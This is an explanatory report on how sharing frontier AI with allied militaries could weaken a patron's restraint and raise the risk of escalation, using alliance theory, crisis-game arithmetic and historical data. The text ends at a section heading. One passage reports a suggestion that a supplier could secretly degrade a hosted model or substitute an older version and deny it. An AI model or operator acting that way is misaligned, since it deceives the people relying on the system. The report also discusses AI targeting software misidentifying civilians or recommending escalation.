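# Sharing Frontier AI with Allied Militaries and the Risk of Unwanted Escalation

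## What does it mean for a patron to lose restraint over an ally?

Powerful states have long protected and armed weaker ones, and worried about what the weaker ones would do with the help. That help now includes frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Officials in Washington decide which NATO allies may use the models with the strongest cyber abilities, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit*. A state that supplies such models may find it harder to restrain its ally and may end up in a war it would otherwise have avoided.

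Suppose a government learns that a rival's missile commander will spend the night in a border town, and its air force wants to bomb the house where he is staying. The government's patron, a much stronger state, objects because the rival also has a powerful ally. A few years earlier, that objection might have prevented the strike, because only the patron had enough analysts to find one man in thousands of hours of drone video. This time the air force's own staff found him in an afternoon, using targeting software that the patron's companies built and still supply.

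The patron in this story is the stronger state, which supplies protection, arms or technology to the weaker state, the client, whether or not a treaty binds the two. Restraint is the patron's ability to stop the client from using force in ways the patron opposes. Escalation is a rise in the violence, geographical reach or number of parties in a conflict. Here, the rival would escalate by answering the strike with missiles, and a state friendly to the rival might then join the conflict.

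Restraint is a patron's ability to stop an ally from acting, so a patron can lose it without noticing. An ally that happens to want what its patron wants will look obedient for years, and the patron will find out whether it can stop the ally only when the two disagree.

### Abandonment and entrapment

A patron that wants to hold a client back can threaten to withdraw its support, but it rarely makes that threat lightly. The standard explanation comes from the political scientist Glenn Snyder. His *The Security Dilemma in Alliance Politics* (1984) describes a tension between two fears that every ally has. Entrapment is when an ally pulls a state into a conflict it did not want, and abandonment is when an ally fails to help a state that needs it. Snyder credited both concepts to Michael Mandelbaum's 1981 book on nuclear weapons, and he used "abandonment" strictly, for a state that breaks a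 specific promise to its ally. Russia declined to fight for Armenia in autumn 2020 on the grounds that their treaty covered Armenian territory and the fighting was in Nagorno-Karabakh. On Russia's reading of the treaty, that was not abandonment in Snyder's sense, though Armenia still had to fight without Russia.

Steps that ease a state's fear of being abandoned by its ally tend to increase its fear of entrapment in the ally's conflicts, and vice versa. If the state backs its ally firmly, the ally has less reason to drift away but may become more stubborn and aggressive towards its enemies. If the state holds back, it runs less risk of entrapment, but the ally may conclude that the alliance is worth little. Snyder compared restraint with deterrence, since a state deters an enemy by threatening to use force and restrains an ally by threatening not to use force on its behalf. A vague commitment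 gives the state more bargaining power over its ally, while a firm and explicit one gives it more leverage over its enemy. Since both will usually hear the same commitment, the patron has to restrain the ally without alienating it while deterring the enemy without provoking it.

The United States tried to manage this risk through the wording of its 1954 treaty with Taiwan. Benson's *Constructing International Security* recounts that the Eisenhower administration promised to defend Taiwan and the nearby Pescadores, but left the small islands just off the Chinese coast, such as Quemoy, to later "mutual agreement". Skirmishes around those islands were constant, and outsiders could not easily tell who had started one. If the treaty had automatically covered them, the Nationalist leader Chiang Kai-shek could have provoked a fight and called on the United States to intervene. Secretary of State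 John Foster Dulles said the treaty would not "enable the Chinese Nationalists to involve us in a war" with China.

The vague wording was a sensible precaution, but its limits showed within four years. When China shelled the islands again in 1958, American leaders still had to choose whether to fight. The Strategist's *How allies pull the US toward nuclear conflict* uses the crisis to illustrate how patrons in general, despite having treaty loopholes, limits on aid and the option of walking away, may still fight because they fear that doing nothing will ruin their credibility.

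Europeans currently worry more about abandonment than entrapment. *High, Dry and Allied* (Rubin, 2026) describes European members of NATO asking whether the United States would honour its duty to defend them. An ally that already doubts its patron may see a refusal to share AI as another sign of abandonment, so withholding the technology can strain the alliance even when it lowers the risk of entrapment.

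### What a patron hands over when it shares AI

"Sharing AI" covers at least five different transactions, and they leave the patron with very different powers afterwards.

A patron keeps the least restraint over an ally when it hands over model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Whoever holds them can run the model without the developer. Developers cannot recall released weights and can hardly monitor their use, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) adds that holders can alter the model and pass it on. Both works concern weights that anyone may download. A patron that gave weights to one defence ministry under a secrecy agreement might keep them out of other hands, but it could not switch the model off and could only refuse to supply the next one.

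Computer chips are similar, except that the client must find a model to run on them. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, says that its products contain no "kill switches", as Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports. American legislators do not seem to want any. The Chip Security Act, a bill that the House Foreign Affairs Committee has passed, would require companies to verify that advanced chips stay in authorized places. Under its text, which CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* quotes in support of the bill, it cannot be read as requiring a kill switch. A patron with such a law would know where its chips were but not what they were computing. Its remaining power would be over who gets new chips first. Gupta (2026), in *What Middle Powers Risk When AI Goes to War*, argues that geopolitics as well as commerce decided which countries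 got priority for Nvidia's Blackwell chips in late 2025.

A patron that supplies a finished military system can keep control over changes to it. When India bought Rafale fighter jets from France, France withheld the source code for the radar, the mission computer and the electronic warfare equipment. Gupta notes that India can fly the aircraft when it likes but needs French permission to modify them substantially, even to fit its own weapons. An AI targeting system sold on the same terms would keep working after a quarrel but slowly fall out of date.

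Hosted access means using a model that runs on the supplier's computers, so the supplier can log, limit or end that use. At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, 2026, the American company Anthropic received a US government order to end all foreign nationals' access to two of its frontier models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic announced the same day, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), that it had to disable both models for every customer to comply. About two weeks later the government relaxed the controls and Anthropic restored worldwide access to Fable 5, Fortune (2026) reported. The government had withdrawn a frontier model from the whole world within hours, but its order also took the model from Americans, so a patron that wants to press one client needs a more precise method. Gupta suggests that a supplier could slow the service, quietly lower the model's accuracy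 or substitute an older version, and deny having done so.

In the last form, the patron keeps the AI and sends the client only its output, such as a translated intercept or a list of probable launch sites. The patron cannot take back a list it has sent, but the list quickly goes out of date and the client has to ask for another. The nearest public example comes from the war between the United States and Iran in 2026, when the satellite imaging company Planet Labs withheld pictures of the region indefinitely at the White House's request and released them only case by case. Under such a scheme, the supplier also learns from each request where the customer is looking.

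### The four quantities that decide restraint

In the earlier air force example, whether the patron can stop the strike depends on how much risk the client will take (its willingness), what it can do alone (its ability), what the patron can withhold (its leverage), and how long the patron has to object (its warning time). Sharing AI can increase or decrease each of these.

The main argument that shared AI makes a client more willing to fight is that it reduces the client's expected losses. Lin-Greenberg (2020), in *Allies and Artificial Intelligence*, argued that autonomous weapons lower the political barriers to an operation by keeping a state's own soldiers out of danger, and that leaders might therefore launch operations they would once have judged too risky or too wasteful. A patron's help may add to this through moral hazard, in which a client takes more risk because someone else bears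 part of the losses. But fear also starts wars, and shared AI may reduce it. A client that can see its rival's forces clearly has less reason to strike early on a false alarm, and one that receives its patron's best technology may feel less alone.

Sharing AI is meant to increase an ally's military ability. Admiral Brad Cooper, who led American forces in the Middle East, said during the Iran war that AI systems helped them "sift through vast amounts of data in seconds", as quoted in the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *How AI-enabled Targeting Could Intensify Global Arms Competition*. With the same tools, a small intelligence service could do work that it used to request from its patron, and the patron would lose the chance to refuse those requests. Greater ability can allow more care, since a force that finds its target precisely can use fewer bombs, but it can also lead to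 faster mistakes. *AI Decision Support Systems*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, lists among the possible failures of such software that it misidentifies civilian targets as military ones or recommends actions that cause unintended escalation.

Leverage depends on the form of sharing and on what else the client could use. A client that rebuilds its targeting around a hosted model gives its patron a powerful new threat, which is to cut off access. This is the best argument that sharing could strengthen restraint, but substitutes weaken it. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy* cites an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, are six months to a year behind the best closed ones. A client that loses its patron's model could therefore switch to one that was close to the frontier a year ago. Microsoft's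 dispute with Israel's defence ministry suggests that the loss can be mild. In September 2025 the company disabled some cloud and AI services for one of the ministry's units, after reports that the unit used them for mass surveillance of Palestinians. An Israeli security official said that this did "no damage to the operational capabilities" of the military, according to an Associated Press story in the Manila Bulletin (2025). The official had good reason to play down any damage, and Microsoft is a company rather than a patron state, so the case shows only that a supplier's refusal may not hurt much.

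A patron's own needs also limit its leverage. Snyder observed that the United States needed to keep its European allies out of Soviet hands, even though it did not need them to defend it as they needed the United States. A client that knows it is too valuable to lose can take threats to cut it off less seriously.

AI looks most worrying for patrons in its effect on warning time. Lin-Greenberg expected faster combat to leave allies less time to consult and compromise. In *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) discuss how the Cold War superpowers kept wars between their clients from becoming wars between themselves. They attribute this partly to having hours to make decisions, and partly to the loose connection between patrons and the forces they backed, which let a patron deny involvement and hold its proxy back. They think autonomous systems and shorter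 decision times could weaken both safeguards.

Hosting could instead strengthen a patron's restraint over an ally, because a supplier that logs a client's queries might see a strike being prepared. How much it sees depends on the contract. Anthropic kept customers' data for 30 days with Fable 5 to detect misuse. Microsoft never looked at the Israeli ministry's content during its review. *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, company president Smith's message explaining the decision to employees, says the review relied on business records and thanks the *Guardian* for reporting based on sources Microsoft could not reach. A patron whose companies host on Microsoft's terms may not learn of a strike until the press reports it.

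### Three outcomes that people confuse

Arguments about "emboldened" allies often conflate three claims: that the client fights more often, that it fights in ways the patron opposes, and that the patron ends up in the war.

A client can fight more without its patron having lost restraint over it. A patron may share AI so that its client can attack a common enemy without American or other foreign troops, and may welcome the attacks. A client can also fight less often and still defy its patron by striking a single target the patron had ruled out. In the Microsoft case, the complaint was about how the Israeli military conducted itself, which a count of its operations would not have measured.

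A patron can enter a war without its client having misbehaved. *Do Alliances and Partnerships Entangle the United States in Conflict?* (Priebe, Rooney and colleagues, 2021), a RAND review of research on American alliances, uses "entrapment" more narrowly than Snyder's readers usually do, to mean wars the United States fought to defend a partner that the US commitment had emboldened. Scholars had identified no such case. But concern for its reputation, or a habit of treating allies' interests as its own, helped to bring the United States into wars in Korea, Vietnam and Libya. The review calls this "entanglement", and it can happen without any recklessness by the client. Shared AI could make entanglement more likely without changing the client's conduct, if a rival came to regard the patron as a party to every strike its software helped to plan.

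### How much of the evidence concerns AI

Very little research addresses how sharing frontier AI would affect a patron's restraint over an ally. In 2020 Lin-Greenberg wrote that scholars had yet to explore how AI would affect multinational military operations. In August 2026 Kempkey and colleagues wrote that research on advanced AI and war had still dealt almost entirely with conflict between great powers. Their own estimates are qualitative. They express confidence about the direction of an effect but do not estimate its size, and their estimates hold only if smaller states get highly capable systems. The largest known military use of frontier AI was by American forces in the war with Iran, so it is evidence of what a patron can do with the technology but only indirect evidence of how a client would behave with it.

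Most evidence about how patrons restrain allies comes from treaties, weapons deliveries and satellite services. These cases remain useful for AI because the incentives do not depend on the technology. A treaty changes what a client expects from its patron but not what weapons it has, so the record of alliances is the best guide to a client's willingness to escalate. Arms deliveries show whether a patron can still influence a client that already has the equipment, and satellite services most resemble a hosted AI model.

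The comparison with arms supply is weakest for model weights. An army that fires its patron's missiles eventually has to ask for more, and the patron can refuse, but a model does not run out. A patron that hands over weights would therefore probably keep less leverage than the history of arms supply suggests. It may have more leverage with a hosted model, which the supplier can shut off in the middle of a war.

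## Why would help from a patron make an ally take more risks?

Scholars usually explain this by comparing a patron's help to insurance. A driver has less reason to slow down on a wet road if an insurer will pay for most of a crash, and a state has less reason to avoid a war if its patron will pay for part of it. *Inducing Deterrence through Moral Hazard in Alliance Contracts* (Benson, Meirowitz and Ramsay, 2013) cites a 1656 treaty as a case of states insuring one another. Brandenburg promised France 2,400 men and 600 horses if France came under attack, and France promised 5,000 men, 1,200 horses and artillery in return.

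Unlike a wet road, which is equally slippery for insured and uninsured drivers, a hostile state can learn what a patron has promised and may leave a well-protected client alone. Moral hazard could therefore prevent wars as well as cause them. Benson and colleagues built a small mathematical game to find out when it does each. They were thinking of treaties and military aid rather than AI, but their reasoning also applies to any help that changes the client's likely losses in a war or its chance of winning.

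### The crisis game

In the game, a challenger wants something the client holds. Everything the client holds is worth 1, and the part in dispute is worth x. The challenger can leave things as they are, in which case the client keeps its 1 and the challenger gains nothing, or it can threaten the client, which must then give way or fight. If the client gives way, it keeps 1 − x.

If the client fights, the challenger wins with probability p and takes everything. Fighting costs the challenger k, so its expected payoff from war is p − k. The client pays its own cost, c, and receives aid worth θ from its patron, so its expected payoff is 1 − p − c + θ. Everyone knows k, but only the client knows c. The challenger knows only the range c falls in, just as a government may know roughly, but not exactly, how much its neighbour's public would put up with.

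The client compares the two outcomes and fights when c is less than x − p + θ. Moral hazard enters through θ. A client whose cost is slightly above x − p would give way if it were alone, but it will fight if the patron promises enough to cover the difference. The patron then bears part of the cost of a war that the client would otherwise have avoided.

The challenger can anticipate this. If F is the probability that the client's cost is low enough for it to fight, a threat is worth F(p − k) + (1 − F)x to the challenger. The first term is the chance of a war times its value to the challenger, and the second is the chance that the client gives way times the value of the stake. The challenger makes the threat if the sum is above zero. More aid raises F, so a threat is more likely to lead to war and less likely to win the stake without one.

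In the original version, two countries that fear the same challenger promise to aid each other. The case of a patron that protects a client but doesn't need protection itself is simpler, because only the patron makes a promise.

### What three sizes of promise do

This example uses invented numbers to show how much depends on the size of the promise. The stake x is 0.6, the challenger's chance of winning p is 0.4, and the client's cost c is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Without aid, the client fights if its cost is below 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, which happens 20% of the time. The table compares a challenger with a high cost of war (k = 0.5) to one with a lower cost (k = 0.3).

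| Promised aid θ | Chance the client would fight | Value of a threat if k = 0.5 | Chance of war if k = 0.5 | Value of a threat if k = 0.3 | Chance of war if k = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0.46 | 20% | 0.50 | 20% |
| 0.4 | 60% | 0.18 | 60% | 0.30 | 60% |
| 0.7 | 90% | −0.03 | 0% | 0.15 | 90% |

When war costs the challenger 0.5, a promise of 0.4 triples the chance of war, while a promise of 0.7 eliminates it. The larger promise makes the client willing to fight nine times in ten, so the challenger expects to lose slightly by making a threat and makes none. With the smaller promise, the client still backs down 40% of the time, and the chance of winning 0.6 without a fight makes a threat worth the risk.

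The challenger stops making the threat once the client would fight six times in seven, which takes a promise of about 0.66. A promise just below that level is the most dangerous, because the challenger still makes the threat and the client fights almost 86% of the time. A real patron cannot measure k or the range of c that precisely, so it may believe it has promised enough to deter the challenger when it has only made the client more willing to fight.

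When war costs the challenger 0.3, no promise of this sort helps. The challenger's chance of winning, p = 0.4, is higher than its cost, k = 0.3, so it gains on average even from a war against a client that is certain to fight. Raising θ then only produces more wars. Whether p exceeds k therefore matters more than how reckless the client is, and a patron can easily misjudge this because it has to estimate how much pain a hostile government would accept.

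### Why patrons make promises that do not deter

Without aid, the client in the example ends up with 0.42 on average, because it usually loses the stake and sometimes fights a damaging war for it. If the promise of 0.7 deters the challenger, the client keeps its full 1 and the patron never has to act on its promise. Benson and colleagues call the client's gain, here 0.58, the deterrence surplus.

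The promise of 0.4 makes the client better off by 0.16 on average but the patron worse off by 0.24, since the patron has to pay in the 60% of cases that end in war. Together they are 0.08 worse off than with no promise. The loss comes from wars in which the client's cost was between 0.2 and 0.6, where the two would have been better off overall if the client had given way.

Sensible allies should therefore promise each other either enough aid to deter a challenger or none. Benson and colleagues prove a version of this. If two countries can both gain safety from an alliance, they always agree on promises large enough to deter the challenger, and if aid cannot make them safe, they promise each other nothing.

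A problem arises when an alliance makes one member safe but not the other. Benson and colleagues use this problem to explain the Franco-Russian alliance of 1893. Russia believed that even a nominal alliance with France would keep Germany from attacking it. France did not expect the same protection, and Russia feared that French confidence might lead to a war over Alsace-Lorraine, which Germany had taken from France in 1871. Russia nevertheless promised France 700,000 to 800,000 troops, about half of its fighting force, in exchange for its own safety. The promise acted as insurance for France, which made a French war more likely.

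A patron that wants something else from its client is in a similar position. It may supply AI to keep an air base, or to stop the client from buying a competitor's system, even if it knows the help will not deter anyone. The amount of help will then depend on how much the patron values that goal, and it could easily fall in the dangerous middle of the table.

Benson, in his book on alliance design, doubts that a patron can control the danger by setting a firm limit on its aid. Once a patron has entered a war, it usually wants to win, and everyone knows it will be tempted to send more than it promised.

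### How AI differs from a promise of troops

So far the aid has only compensated the client for its losses. Benson and colleagues also consider aid that raises the client's chance of winning by r. Shared AI is closer to this kind of aid if it helps the client find targets or intercept missiles. The client's choice changes exactly as before, since it now fights when c is below x − p + r. But this aid also affects the challenger, for whom a war is now worth only p − r − k.

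Improving the client's odds of winning therefore deters a challenger with less help than covering costs does. In the example with k = 0.5, raising the client's chance of victory by about 0.36 is enough, compared with 0.66 for a promise to cover costs. That is still a lot to ask, since it cuts the challenger's chance of victory from 40% to about 4%. A gain of 0.2 would halve the challenger's chance, which would be a remarkable achievement for any software. But it raises the chance of war from 20% to 40%, because it makes the client bolder while making a threat is still worthwhile for the challenger.

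Improving a client's odds and promising to defend it work better together. In the less destructive war, with k = 0.3, a promise of 0.7 led to war 90% of the time. Suppose the patron first improves the client's odds by 0.2. The challenger would now win only 20% of the time, too rarely to make up for its losses in a war. It would still gain from making threats, because six clients in ten would give way. Adding a promise of 0.5 raises the chance that the client would fight to 90%, and the challenger stops making threats. Technology alone would have left the chance of war at 40%. So a patron that supplies AI instead of a security guarantee, hoping to stay out of trouble, could end up with more wars than one that supplies both.

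AI may also reduce the client's own losses, for instance by keeping its soldiers out of danger. Cutting c by 0.2 affects the client's choice as much as a promise of 0.2, but the patron does not have to provide that 0.2.

AI is also cheaper to share than troops or ammunition. Benson and colleagues show that two allies that cannot deter a challenger will still help each other if improving the recipient's odds costs the helper less than the improvement is worth to the recipient. Troops and ammunition often cost too much to meet that condition. A copy of a model costs its developer almost nothing, and even hosted access costs far less than an armoured division. The theory therefore predicts that patrons will share AI with clients even when the alliance cannot deter a challenger. Both would gain, and the client would fight more often.

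A patron that has promised troops can also decide not to send them when war begins, and the fear that it might is one reason for the client to be careful. Handing over model weights removes that fear, because the patron cannot take them back. Hosted access preserves some of it, because the patron can cut the client off, although it would have to do so during a crisis and in front of its other allies.

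An alliance can also lead to war before the patron's help has changed the ally's behavior. *Commitment Problems in Alliance Formation* (Benson and Smith 2022) points out that an alliance may deter an enemy once it exists but may provoke one while it is still being formed, because the enemy sees that its position is about to get worse and has a reason to strike first. Benson and Smith find this logic in the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1954 and in some rounds of NATO expansion. Such wars are rare, which they attribute to the future allies' ability to offer the enemy concessions that make up for its coming losses. In their account, these bargains are possible only if the alliance's strength, or the speed at which it takes effect, is limited.

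Sharing AI seems to both lower and raise the risk that an enemy attacks preventively. A client can get access to a hosted model in a day, which leaves the enemy little time to attack first. But the client will need months to train staff and connect its sensors, and the enemy can watch this happen. A patron that cannot say how strong its next model will be also cannot easily promise the enemy a limit on its help.

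### A client that starts the crisis

The client in the crisis game can only respond to a threat, which is the main reason boldness looks so useful in the table. Patrons who fear entrapment mostly worry about a client that makes the first move, as Washington feared Chiang Kai-shek would at Quemoy.

The same equations apply if the client and its rival swap roles. Suppose the client is the challenger and the rival has its own protector, which has promised aid of 0.7. With the other values from the bottom row of the table (x = 0.6, p = 0.4 and k = 0.5), the rival would fight nine times in ten. A threat is then worth −0.03 to the client, so the client does not make one.

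Now the client's patron supplies AI that lowers the client's cost of war from 0.5 to 0.4. War becomes worth 0 to the client on average, and there is still a one-in-ten chance that the rival gives way, so a threat is worth 0.06. The client makes the threat, and the chance of war rises from zero to 90%. If the AI instead raises the client's chance of winning from 0.4 to 0.5, the effect is similar. The rival gives way a little more often because it is less likely to win, and the chance of war is 80%.

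The example deliberately uses numbers close to the tipping point, and a more cautious client would need more help before it acted. But the direction of the effect does not depend on the numbers, because help that lowers k or raises p always makes a threat more attractive to the state considering it. A bolder defender can deter an attack, but if the client is the attacker, its boldness keeps the peace only if the other side surrenders, which the patron may not want either.

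Patrons have long dealt with this problem by promising help only if someone else starts the war. Benson counted 259 alliances between 1816 and 2000 that aimed to deter threats to an ally. Of these, 139 promised help only if a state outside the alliance started the conflict, while 74 promised it unconditionally. Such a condition works when the patron can tell who started the conflict, and fails where skirmishes are constant.

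AI is harder than troops to offer for defence only. A patron can keep its troops at home if its ally attacks first, but software that finds a rival's missile launchers works equally well for defence and for a surprise strike. To limit AI to defence, the patron would have to supply it only after a war had begun, when an untrained army could make little use of it, or keep the power to switch it off.

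### Ambiguity as a means of restraint

Some patrons leave open whether they will help, hoping to both frighten the enemy and worry the client. In Benson's count, 46 of the 259 alliances did not automatically oblige their members to intervene.

Ambiguity would be a mistake in the basic crisis game. A client that sees a four-in-seven chance of receiving 0.7 will treat it as a promise of 0.4, which led to war 60% of the time. A patron should speak clearly if the client only ever responds to threats, and be ambiguous only if the client might otherwise cause trouble.

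*The Deterrence-Versus-Restraint Dilemma in Extended Deterrence* (Zagare and Kilgour, 2006) models a dispute between a challenger and a client that has a patron. The challenger may make a demand, and the client may concede or hold firm. If the client holds firm, the patron chooses whether to support it. If the patron does, the challenger either backs down or goes to war. If it does not, the client loses the dispute and may leave the patron for another partner.

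The patron in this model cares little about the dispute but a good deal about its relationship with the client. In a numerical example, losing the client is worth 0 to the patron, war is worth 1, and a client that loses the dispute but stays loyal is worth 2. Suppose the challenger is sure to fight. Supporting the client then gives the patron 1, while refusing gives it 2 if the client stays and 0 if the client leaves. Support is therefore the better choice if the client is more likely than not to leave when refused. When everyone believes the client would probably leave, the patron is certain to support it, and even a determined challenger stays away.

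If the client will probably stay, a firm promise is not believable, because the patron would clearly rather let the client lose than fight. The patron then does best by supporting the client some of the time, which Zagare and Kilgour call a straddle strategy. In their example, when the chance that the client will leave is slightly below one half, the patron's best choice is to give support half the time. The client values an immediate concession at 2, a war fought with support at 4 and abandonment at 0, so with a 50% chance of support, a loyal client can expect the same value from resisting as from conceding. It would always resist if support were more likely and always concede if support were less likely.

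This restrains the client, but it deters only a challenger that would rather back down than fight. Zagare and Kilgour apply this to Sir Edward Grey, the British foreign secretary, who for years refused to say whether Britain would fight for France. His policy seemed to work in the Moroccan crisis of 1911 but failed in 1914. Snyder and Sergei Sazonov, then the Russian foreign minister, both suggested that a clear warning to Germany might have prevented the war. Zagare and Kilgour reply that Grey could not have given a credible warning, because the cabinet was divided over the war and the public wanted to stay out of it until German troops entered Belgium.

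Surprisingly, in their game a client's freedom to leave makes deterrence stronger. Timothy Crawford, who studied the same British policy, had concluded that a patron in the middle does better when the other states have few alternatives to it. Benson objects to the argument on different grounds, noting that the United States was vague about Quemoy in 1954 although it did not fear that Chiang Kai-shek would change sides, and that Taiwan today has no other protector to turn to. He suggests that a patron can simply promise to intervene with some probability, for example by leaving the decision to an outside body whose vote nobody can predict.

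These disagreements matter for AI because clients often have good alternatives. A client that could switch to a competing supplier or a downloadable model can threaten to leave, and by Zagare and Kilgour's reasoning its patron will feel obliged to back it firmly. Firm backing may deter the client's enemies, but it removes the doubt about support that kept the client careful. A patron that hosts the model can still create some doubt by refusing to say whether it would continue the service in a war the client started.

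### Does a bolder client mean more war?

Help can even make a client more willing to compromise. Benson and colleagues report a 2009 model by Amy Yuen in which an alliance leads the client to offer the challenger a small concession and avoid a war, provided that fighting would be damaging enough to the client. The client cannot make a small concession in the crisis game, because it either keeps the whole stake or loses it, but the table suggests why help might lead to one. With k = 0.5, a threat is worth 0.46 to the challenger when the client has no aid and 0.18 when it has aid of 0.4. A much smaller concession could therefore satisfy the challenger in advance, and a client that would have refused to make the larger one might agree to it.

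In work mainly about outside intervention in civil wars, Robert Rauchhaus raises a broader objection. He argues that scholars who blame moral hazard for violence explain why a rebel group or an ally becomes bolder when it expects help, but not why its enemy, which can see the same help coming, fails to back down. If both sides adjusted, outside help would change the terms of a settlement but not the chance of war.

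Benson and colleagues accept the point and say that their model meets it, since deterrence works in the bottom row of the table because the challenger backs down. The model also explains why the challenger goes ahead in the other rows. In the middle row, it goes ahead because it does not know the client's cost and the client may well give way. If k is 0.3, it goes ahead because war itself is profitable. A scholar who blames a war on a patron's help should be able to say which of these reasons applied.

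The reply depends on the challenger knowing about the help. Suppose the patron promises 0.7 in secret. The challenger, with k = 0.5, still thinks the client will fight only 20% of the time, so it makes the threat. The client now fights 90% of the time, so a promise that would have prevented war if it were public makes war very likely.

Benson and colleagues assume that everyone knows the terms of an alliance, which is reasonable for a published treaty or troops stationed on a border but much less so for AI. A rival might know that the client has access to an American model without knowing whether its officers use it well, and military agencies tend to keep such details secret so that enemies cannot adapt. Shared AI could then make the client bolder while its rival kept making threats as if nothing had changed.

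## Have alliances made states more aggressive?

In Benson, Meirowitz and Ramsay's crisis game, a patron's promise can prevent a war or cause one, depending on the size of the promise and the rival's costs. Nobody can measure those quantities in a real crisis, so political scientists have counted disputes in the historical record. They list every pair of states twice for each year. One entry for 1938 records whether Germany started a militarized dispute with Poland, and another records whether Poland started one with Germany. A militarized dispute is a threat, display or use of force by one state against another. They then compare states that had allies with states that had none, allowing for other things that make conflict more likely, such as a shared border.

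With the data arranged this way, a researcher can study deterrence by checking whether rivals start fewer disputes with a state that has an ally. To study emboldenment, the researcher has to count the disputes that the allied state starts. Most of the literature is about deterrence, and some of its findings are easy to mistake for evidence of emboldenment.

### The terms of the promise

Leeds (2003), in *Do Alliances Deter Aggression?*, argued that alliances matter because they give a potential attacker information about who else is likely to fight. She sorted alliances from 1816 to 1944 by what their members had promised. Rivals started fewer disputes with states whose allies had promised to defend them. States whose allies had promised to join an attack, or to stay neutral, started more disputes themselves.

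The result for defence pacts did not hold when *Unpacking Alliances* (Benson, 2011) extended the analysis to 2000. Across 172,196 yearly entries, defence pacts lowered the odds of an attack by only about 7%, and the estimate was too imprecise to rule out no effect. The finding about offensive pacts disappeared when Benson removed 215 of the 69,730 entries for the earlier period. More than a third of those 215 came from 1939 to 1944.

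Benson thought the standard dataset's categories were the problem, because they treated three very different treaties as the same kind of defence pact. Britain's 1939 agreement with Poland obliged it to help if Poland considered it vital to resist a German threat by force, so Poland could expect help even in a war that it began to head off a German attack. The Triple Alliance of 1882 between Germany, Austria-Hungary and Italy covered only unprovoked attacks, and each member could judge for itself who had done the provoking. The American treaty with Taiwan left the decision to fight to each side's constitutional processes, so Taiwan could not be certain of help even if China attacked first.

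He therefore sorted alliances by purpose and by what triggers the promise. The table lists his categories and the estimated effect of each compared with having no alliance.

| Kind of promise | Example | Number, 1816–2000 | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defend the ally if someone attacks it | Most defence pacts | 139 | Rivals start 18% fewer disputes with the ally |
| Defend the ally, even if it strikes first at a threat | Soviet Union and Romania, 1948 | 64 | Rivals start 25% more disputes with the ally |
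| Perhaps defend the ally | United States and Taiwan, 1954 | 64 | No clear effect |
| Join the ally in any war | Germany and Italy, 1939 | 33 | The ally starts 249% more disputes |
| Use force unless a target meets a stated demand | Britain and France against the Netherlands, 1832 | 19 | No clear effect |

Benson's later book sorts its 259 deterrent alliances into the same three groups as the first three rows, but it defines the boundary between unconditional and ambiguous promises differently.

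Only conditional promises clearly deter, and their effect is modest. A state without allies faces about a 63 in 10,000 chance that a given rival will start a dispute with it in a given year, and a conditional promise cuts this to 52. The protection is better for small states backed by a great power. Their chance of suffering a violent attack falls from 51 in 10,000 to 31. Unconditional promises seem to attract attacks, perhaps because a rival that expects the protected state to strike has a reason to attack first. Great powers that held such a promise from another great power were almost three times as likely to suffer a violent attack as those without one.

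When Benson grouped all the deterrent promises together, he found almost no effect, because the helpful and harmful ones largely cancelled out. Readers can therefore infer little about a client's chances of peace from the fact that it has a treaty unless they also know the treaty's conditions. However, the estimate for conditional promises weakens if the analysis leaves out shared borders or the similarity of the two states' alliances.

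The 25% in the table counts attacks on the client, not attacks by the client, so it is not direct evidence of emboldenment. A bold client might have provoked its rivals, but a frightened client might also have obtained an unconditional promise because war was already close, as Benson notes. The 249% does count what the ally started, but it comes from only 33 treaties, and governments that agree to join each other in any war often already have one in mind.

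Scholars disagree even about whether defensive alliances deter conflict, as Leeds and Johnson argue, or provoke it, as Kenwick, Vasquez and Powers argue. *When Do Defensive Alliances Provoke Rather than Deter?* re-examines both camps' data after dropping cases that a formal model shows to be irrelevant. The results suggest that alliances provoke conflict only when the two sides have no recent history of conflict or alliances, and deter it when they do. If so, a patron is less likely to provoke conflict by backing a client against an old rival than against a neighbour the client has not recently fought.

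### Clients that want more than they have

Johnson and Leeds (2011) checked whether states with defence pacts started more disputes and found no sign that they did. Benson, Bentley and Ray (2013), in *Ally provocateur*, found this unsurprising because the test mixed promises that restrain a client with promises that do not. They also expected a promise to embolden only a client that wanted something, so they looked separately at "revisionist" states, which had said publicly that they wanted to change another state's territory, government or policy. Their data cover 188,326 entries from 1816 to 2000, all for pairs of states that were neighbours or included at least one great power.

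The raw counts fit their theory. Revisionist states with an unconditional promise started a dispute in 109 of 159 cases (69%), compared with 1,505 of 3,067 (49%) for those without one. Among states that were not revisionist, those with an unconditional promise started disputes slightly less often (0.2% of cases against 0.3%), so the promise does not seem to make these states aggressive.

The size of the effect is harder to judge once the model includes other causes of conflict. Benson, Bentley and Ray call the effect dramatic, but their table of predicted probabilities shows almost none. A revisionist state starts a dispute 32.1% of the time with no alliance and 32.5% of the time with an unconditional one. The table's figures are sums of effects calculated separately for an average pair of states, whose chance of a dispute in any year is only about 0.3%. An alliance that adds very little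 to a 0.3% chance can add much more for a state that already starts disputes a third of the time. Applying the model's coefficients directly to a revisionist state gives a rise from about 32% to about 47% with an unconditional alliance, and to about 35% with a conditional one.

A rise of 15 percentage points is large enough to worry a patron, but it rests on only 159 cases. In the full model, the significance test for these cases combines the effect of the promise with the much larger effect of being revisionist, so it does not show whether the promise's effect is reliable on its own. That effect is statistically significant in a simpler model that leaves out the other causes of conflict. The label "revisionist" is also a problem. Half of all revisionist cases include a dispute that the state started, which suggests that the people who compiled the data often noticed a state's ambitions because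 it had acted on them. A state that wanted its neighbour's land but kept quiet about it would count as contented.

### Gains without a fight

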